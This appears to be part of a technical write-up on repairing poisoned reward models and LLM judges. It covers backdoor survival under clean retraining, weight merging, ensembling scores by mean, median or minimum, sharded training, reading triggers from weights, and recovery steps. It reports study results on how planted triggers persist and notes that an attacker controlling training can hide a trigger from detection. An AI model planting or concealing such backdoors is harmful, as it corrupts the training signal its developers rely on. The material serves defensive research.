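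Nobody appears to have tested this, although the experiment would be simple. Researchers could give a policy with an inherited backdoor the eight open questions and a set of harmless agent tasks, with and without the trigger. A policy trained with a clean reward model would be the control. If the trigger affected only the answers to harmful requests, that would suggest a narrow reaction. If it also caused misbehavior on the harmless questions and tasks, they would still need to block the policy's usual actions, or make them backfire, to find out whether it was pursuing an objective.

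## Removing a backdoor by retraining, averaging or combining reward models

A developer who finds a backdoor in a reward model can discard the model, but replacing it takes a new training run and comparisons from a trustworthy source. Three repairs might avoid some of that work. Continued training on clean comparisons takes part of one training run, but it is dependable only if those comparisons contain the trigger. Averaging weights requires at least one more trained model, though the result takes no more compute to run than the original. Combining the scores of several models also requires extra models, and it multiplies the compute needed for each score. Averaging and combining are dependable only if some of the models lack the backdoor.

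An even easier repair for an LLM judge changes only its prompt, not its weights. Tong and colleagues added five example verdicts, with reasons, to the prompts of their poisoned judges. In the attack with full access to the data, the judge that chooses between two answers then agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 85% of clean comparisons, up from 54%. It still chose the attacker's model 94% of the time, down from 95%. Because clean accuracy can recover while the backdoor remains, a check after any repair has to include the trigger.

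### Continued training on clean comparisons

Suppose again that a trigger in the response adds a bonus b to its score. When neither response in a comparison contains the trigger, b appears in neither score, so the gradient for b is zero and training on any number of such comparisons would leave b unchanged.

Lowering b takes counterexamples, pairs in which the response with the trigger loses. Suppose the data contains n poisoned pairs, in which the triggered response wins, and m counterexamples, and that the two responses in each pair are otherwise equally good. The model gives the triggered response a probability of σ(b) of winning, so the loss is

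loss(b) = −n · log σ(b) − m · log σ(−b)

The slope of this loss is −n · σ(−b) + m · σ(b). It is zero when σ(b) / σ(−b) = n/m. That ratio of probabilities equals e^b, so the loss is lowest at

b = ln(n/m)

With 200 poisoned pairs and 50 counterexamples, the trigger's bonus, b, settles at 1.39, and the triggered response wins 80% of the time. It takes 200 counterexamples to bring b to zero. With no counterexamples, the loss keeps falling as b grows, so only regularization and the length of training limit b. Under plain gradient descent, once b is large, doubling the training time adds about 0.7 to it.

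Regularization does little to remove a bonus the model has already learned. Weight decay, a common form, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, a thousand steps would reduce b by about 0.1%.

Counterexamples have less effect when the triggered response is also the worse one, because its lower quality already explains why it lost. If it is 2 points worse in every pair, the best value of b rises by 2, to 3.39 in the example, and bringing b to zero takes about 1,480 counterexamples instead of 200. If a developer deletes the poisoned pairs and trains only on counterexamples, nothing stops b from falling below zero, which turns the trigger into a penalty. To avoid this, the developer can add the trigger to the better response in half of the pairs and to the worse response in the other half. With correct labels, the training loss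 is then lowest at b = 0.

The same reasoning applies to a trigger in the prompt. If the trigger reverses the model's judgment, retraining on trigger-free comparisons improves that judgment but leaves the reversal in place, so the model's rankings could become more consistently wrong when the trigger is present. The repair set has to include correctly labeled pairs with the trigger in the prompt.

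In a real reward model, the weights that process the trigger also process ordinary text, so clean training can accidentally weaken or strengthen the trigger's bonus. Large enough updates can overwrite it entirely. How much clean training changes the bonus has to be measured experimentally.

### Backdoors that survived clean training

Tong and colleagues continued training their poisoned judges on clean data. In the attack with full access and a rare word as the trigger, the grading judge had given a 5 to 94% of triggered answers, and retraining cut that to 6%. But the average grade of triggered answers fell only from 4.90 to 2.79, while the unpoisoned judge had given such answers an average of 1.51. More than a third of the inflation remained, even though the drop in 5s suggests that the backdoor was almost gone. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers also fell from 45% to 35%, a difference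 of eight answers out of 80.

Clean training had almost no effect in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). The paper used small language models that answered questions about capital cities correctly unless a trigger phrase appeared, in which case they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. After one pass of clean fine-tuning on 17 of these models, the trigger still worked 99% of the time on average. It is unclear why the judge changed so much more, because the two experiments differ in model, task and training settings.

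*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tracked a backdoor through three later stages of clean training. In the most effective version of the attack, the poisoned documents stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose, and the trigger was a kind of file path. The attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 92.0% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after GRPO. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the rates were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%.

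The success rate was low before the first of these clean stages because the model had not yet learned the request format. Clean training taught it the format, and the backdoor then appeared. A developer who tests a base model before turning it into a reward model could miss a backdoor for the same reason.

These rates count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked, so they show that the backdoor survived but not how much it weakened. They also come from policies rather than reward models, and clean DPO did suppress the backdoor that Sanderson and colleagues planted during fine-tuning.

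After continued training, the tester should compare both accuracy and margins with and without the trigger. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on comparisons with randomly swapped labels and found that accuracy and the average margin did not decline together. Halving the margin took about 16% swapped labels for a model with 86 million parameters and about 33% for one with 2 billion. A repair could likewise leave clean accuracy intact but shrink the ordinary margins, which would weaken the signal that trains the policy.

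### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean comparisons while the poisoned ones remain in the training set may make the backdoor worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a backdoor when clean data of the same kind is added.

In their main experiment, a Qwen3-8B model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers, none containing any German, for users named Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the fine-tuned copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so longer training was not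 the cause.

That experiment relies on signals hidden in the output of a related model, but the effect also appeared in a small image classifier trained with openly false labels. The poisoned images showed the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, all labeled 7. After training on 500 of them, along with correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labeled 9.8% of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%. The patch worked on the digits 0 to 4 both before and after this addition, so the clean images extended the backdoor to digits the attacker had never poisoned.

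Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears together with a particular kind of task, so the model can attribute the unusual behavior to either. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task and leave the trigger. A simple regression model of this process predicts how much of the behavior the trigger will activate:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

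Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poisoned task. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the behavior to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 matching clean examples. Adding unrelated clean data instead leaves L at 0.03. With all the matching clean data but only 100 poisoned examples, L is 0.06.

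The experimental results match the formula on unrelated data, since the German answers disappeared when general instructions replaced the clean number lists. The formula fails in other cases, such as when a Gemma model learned the behavior from 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. The effect also depended on the optimizer, and the language models were small.

Nobody appears to have tested this on reward models. Clarke and colleagues trained on the clean and poisoned examples together, so their results don't show that a later clean stage would strengthen a backdoor. The results are a reason not to try to dilute poisoned comparisons with clean ones while the poisoned ones are still in the dataset. They also suggest that a suspicious batch is better tested by comparing a reward model trained on the whole dataset with one trained on the dataset without the batch than by training a model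 on the batch alone.

### Averaging the weights of several models

A developer can often average the weights of two reward models that started from the same pretrained model and get a working model. If one adds 4 points to responses containing the trigger and the other adds none, the average might add about 2. This still reverses any ranking in which the triggered response would otherwise trail by less than 2 points, but adding more clean models to the average would lower the bonus further.

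Tong and colleagues tried this on their judges. They had no clean model to add, so they averaged two poisoned judges with equal weight, one that gives grades and one that chooses between two answers. Both had started from the same Mistral model and had learned the rare-word trigger. The table shows the attack success rate and the agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean input, each before and after merging.

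| Task and attacker's access | Attack success | Agreement on clean input |
|---|---|---|
| Grading, web poisoning | 1.3%, 1.3% | 55.0%, 35.0% |
| Grading, annotator | 25.0%, 0% | 46.2%, 42.5% |
| Grading, full access | 93.8%, 0% | 45.0%, 53.8% |
| Choosing, web poisoning | 31.2%, 46.2% | 65.0%, 68.8% |
| Choosing, annotator | 25.0%, 12.5% | 43.8%, 68.8% |
| Choosing, full access | 95.0%, 58.8% | 53.8%, 56.2% |

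Merging brought the judge's grades nearly back to normal. In the full-access setting, the average grade for triggered answers fell from 4.90 to 1.62, close to the 1.61 that GPT-4o-mini gave them. None of the 80 answers received the top grade, so the true rate of top grades is probably below 4%.

Merging only partly repaired the judge's choices between answers. Under full access, the merged judge preferred the attacker's model 58.8% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the unpoisoned judge, so about half of the attack's effect remained. In the web-poisoning setting, the attacker's share rose after merging. The paper's abstract reports that merging reduces the success rate to near zero, but this is true only of the grading results.

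Surprisingly, merging two poisoned models worked. Tong and colleagues argue that halving each model's changes dilutes its backdoor. The backdoors also corrupted different outputs, a grade in one judge and a letter in the other, so each judge may have acted as a partly clean model for the other's task. If so, merging two grading judges trained on the same poisoned data would help much less, but Tong and colleagues did not report that test.

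Researchers first averaged reward models to deal with random errors in labels. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) trained several reward models on the same comparisons of summaries, varying the order of the data and the training settings. When they swapped 25% of the labels at random, averaging the models' weights reproduced fewer of the false labels than averaging their scores did. Weight averaging was also more accurate on summaries from new sources.

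In their analysis of a simplified network, a feature affects the score only if one layer detects it and the next gives it weight. If a share p of the models has learned the feature, averaging their scores multiplies its effect by p, while averaging their weights multiplies it by p². For example, if one model in five gives a trigger 10 extra points, averaging scores leaves a bonus of 2 and averaging weights leaves 0.4. Neither method reduces the effect if every model has learned the feature.

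Each training run tends to memorize different random errors, so p is small for those features. A planted trigger is a consistent pattern, and every model trained on the same poisoned comparisons is likely to learn it. If they all do, p = 1, p² = 1, and the full bonus of 10 remains. Shuffling the data or changing the learning rate does not make the models independent enough for this defense to work. WARM did not test planted triggers.

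After merging, the tester should repeat the trigger tests on every task the model performs, since the judge passed them when grading responses but failed when choosing between them. The tester should also measure the trigger's effect on each of the original models. If all of them respond to it, a good result after merging is probably fragile.

### Combining scores with a mean, a median or a minimum

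A developer can instead keep the reward models separate, have each one score every response, and combine the scores. Suppose a weak response deserves 1 point and a better one deserves 2. A trigger in the weak response adds 10 points to its score from any model that has the backdoor. The table shows the weak response's combined score from five models, in bold where it beats the better response.

| Models with the backdoor | Mean | Median | Minimum |
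|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | **3** | 1 | 1 |
| Two | **5** | 1 | 1 |
| Three | **7** | **11** | 1 |
| Four | **9** | **11** | 1 |
| Five | **11** | **11** | **11** |

When the scores of five reward models are combined, one backdoored model is enough to make the mean favor the trigger. Taking the median works until a majority of the models have the backdoor, and taking the minimum works as long as one model is clean. No way of combining the scores helps if all five models have the backdoor.

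The minimum looks safest here only because this trigger raises scores. Suppose a trigger in the prompt instead makes one of the five models reverse its judgment, scoring the better response −2 and the weak one −1. Those become the minimum scores, so the weak response wins. The better response still wins under the median (2 to 1) and the mean (1.2 to 0.6). A single model can control the minimum if its backdoor lowers scores, so the median is the safer choice when nobody knows the trigger's effect.

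The median and the minimum also require scores on a common scale. A model whose scores are all 5 points lower than the others' would set the minimum every time, even if it ranked the responses in the same order. Before combining the scores, the developer can subtract each model's score for a shared reference response from its other scores, and should also check that the models' scores cover similar ranges. Letting the models vote on each pair of responses avoids this problem.

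No known study directly tests these rules on reward models with a planted trigger. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste et al. (2024) trained reward models on data with 25% label noise. Conservative ways of combining the models' scores practically stopped best-of-N selection from exploiting their errors. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), two reward models filter each other's training pairs, which improved results on a standard benchmark by up to 9.94 points when 40% of the labels were noisy. *SAFER* (2025) lists COBRA, by Haider et al., among methods that filter preference data with heuristics or ensembles. Success against noise may not carry over to backdoors, because models trained on the same poisoned source could agree on the false labels. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that ensembles and averaged models keep some exploitable blind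 spots even without an attacker.

### Separating the training data

The best way to keep some of the models clean is to train them on different data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) builds on a method that divides the training examples into separate shards, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote. Changing one example affects only one shard, so it can change at most one vote, which narrows the winner's lead by at most 2. If the lead is at least 2k + 1 votes, changing k training examples cannot alter the result. In the paper's experiments with language models, the method cut the success rate of backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%.

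The guarantee is weak against an attacker who controls many comparisons. Protecting one ranking against 212 poisoned pairs, the number in Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack, would require the winner to lead by 425 votes. That would take at least 425 reward models, each trained on about 100 of the 42,500 comparisons.

A random split into five shards would not isolate the poison either, because each shard would receive about 42 of the 212 poisoned pairs and still have a poisoning rate of 0.5%. If the developer instead puts all of an annotator's comparisons into the same shard, one malicious annotator can corrupt only one of the five models. A four-to-one vote then has a lead of 3, so no single annotator could have changed the ranking. Grouping comparisons by data supplier or public dataset works the same way.

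*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) gives a related guarantee for numerical scores. It trains models on separate shards of the data, takes their median prediction, and calculates how many training examples an attacker could add or delete before the median might leave a chosen range. With five reward models trained on separate shards, the median stays within the range of the clean models' scores if no more than two shards contain poison.

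Splitting the data also means that each model learns from fewer comparisons, which may lower its clean accuracy, and that every response needs several scores. The developer should use the trigger to test both the individual models and their combined score. If three of five models respond to it, the sources were less separate than recorded.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

The developer must know the trigger to make the most precise repairs, such as using balanced counterexamples or suppressing the sparse features that respond to the trigger. In work from November 2026, Khilar describes a way to find part of a trigger without running the suspect model.

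The method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted reference, usually the result of fine-tuning the same base model on clean data. For every token in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the difference in weights acts on that token in the early layers:

salience(token) = ‖ΔW · x(token)‖

Here ΔW is the difference between the two sets of weights, x(token) is the token's internal representation at that layer of the base model, and the double bars mean the length of the resulting vector. Raw salience is almost useless because any fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens. Khilar therefore converts it into a standard score, using about five additional clean fine-tuned models to measure what is normal for each token. The token with the highest score is the suspected trigger.

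Khilar settled on the procedure before testing it on 14 newly trained models with ordinary backdoors, none of which were reward models. In all 14, the token ranked first out of about 50,000 was part of the trigger phrase. The models had about 360 million parameters, and the attacker had put the trigger into 12.5% of the training prompts, far more than the 0.5% that can corrupt a reward model.

An attacker who knows about the method and controls the training can hide the trigger from the method without weakening the backdoor, but an annotator who only submits comparisons lacks that control. The method is therefore more promising for a reward model that the developer trained on outside data than for one that a stranger trained and published.

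The score also identifies a trace of the trigger but not the mechanism behind the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The trigger was also still the top token in one model that had lost its backdoor. Reading the weights can therefore suggest a trigger to test but can't show whether a repair worked.

After the method identified a token, an edit that stopped the early layers from responding to it reduced the average success rate from 100% to 14% across 17 models. In a few of those models, the backdoor remained or ordinary accuracy fell. Deleting the token from the prompt was simpler and worked slightly better. In a comparison on six models, deletion left a success rate of 5%, against 10% for the edit. A developer could filter a reward model's inputs this way as a stopgap, but the filter would miss variants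 of the trigger that don't contain the deleted token.

### Steps after a suspected poisoning

The developer should first stop training policies with the reward model and save untouched copies of the model, its data, the policy checkpoints and the logs of scored responses. The developer should then confirm the backdoor with paired tests and a control model, because if the weakness arose without an attacker, retraining on the same kind of data could reproduce it.

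The developer should then trace the poisoned comparisons to their source and remove everything from that source, even if they also add clean comparisons. Removing only the pairs that contain the known trigger is risky, because the same person may have planted another trigger.

The next step is to train a new reward model from a checkpoint that wasn't trained on the suspect data. For a model like Rando and Tramèr's, that checkpoint must predate the fine-tuning stage, which also used the poisoned responses. Retraining this way doesn't require knowing the trigger, and the developer doesn't have to determine whether continued training erased the backdoor. If the developer can't identify the source of the suspect data, the best alternative is to train models on separate sources and combine them by a vote or a median. Either way, the replacement has to pass tests with the known trigger, its variants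 and ordinary pairs.

Replacing a poisoned reward model does not repair a policy that has already trained on its scores. If the developer used the scores only for best-of-N selection, the policy needs no retraining. After reinforcement learning or rejection sampling, the developer should search the logs for the trigger in both prompts and responses, then test whether the backdoor has transferred to the policy. If it has, the safest course is to return to the last checkpoint before the poisoned rewards and train again with the new reward model. The developer should test that checkpoint too, because a poisoned reward model can preserve a backdoor the policy already had.

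There is little reason to retrain the policy if the trigger is known, complete logs contain neither the trigger nor any variant that activates the reward model, and the policy passes the transfer tests. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot search the logs or test the policy for it, so retraining is the cautious choice for any policy whose failure could do serious harm.

A policy trained with DPO on the suspect comparisons should be rolled back to a checkpoint from before that stage. A low rate of bad outputs doesn't establish that the policy is clean, since the models in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* had learned the poisoned preference far more thoroughly than was evident from their answers to new prompts. Continuing to train the existing policy on clean data would take less work, but this suppressed one planted backdoor and left another at 92%.
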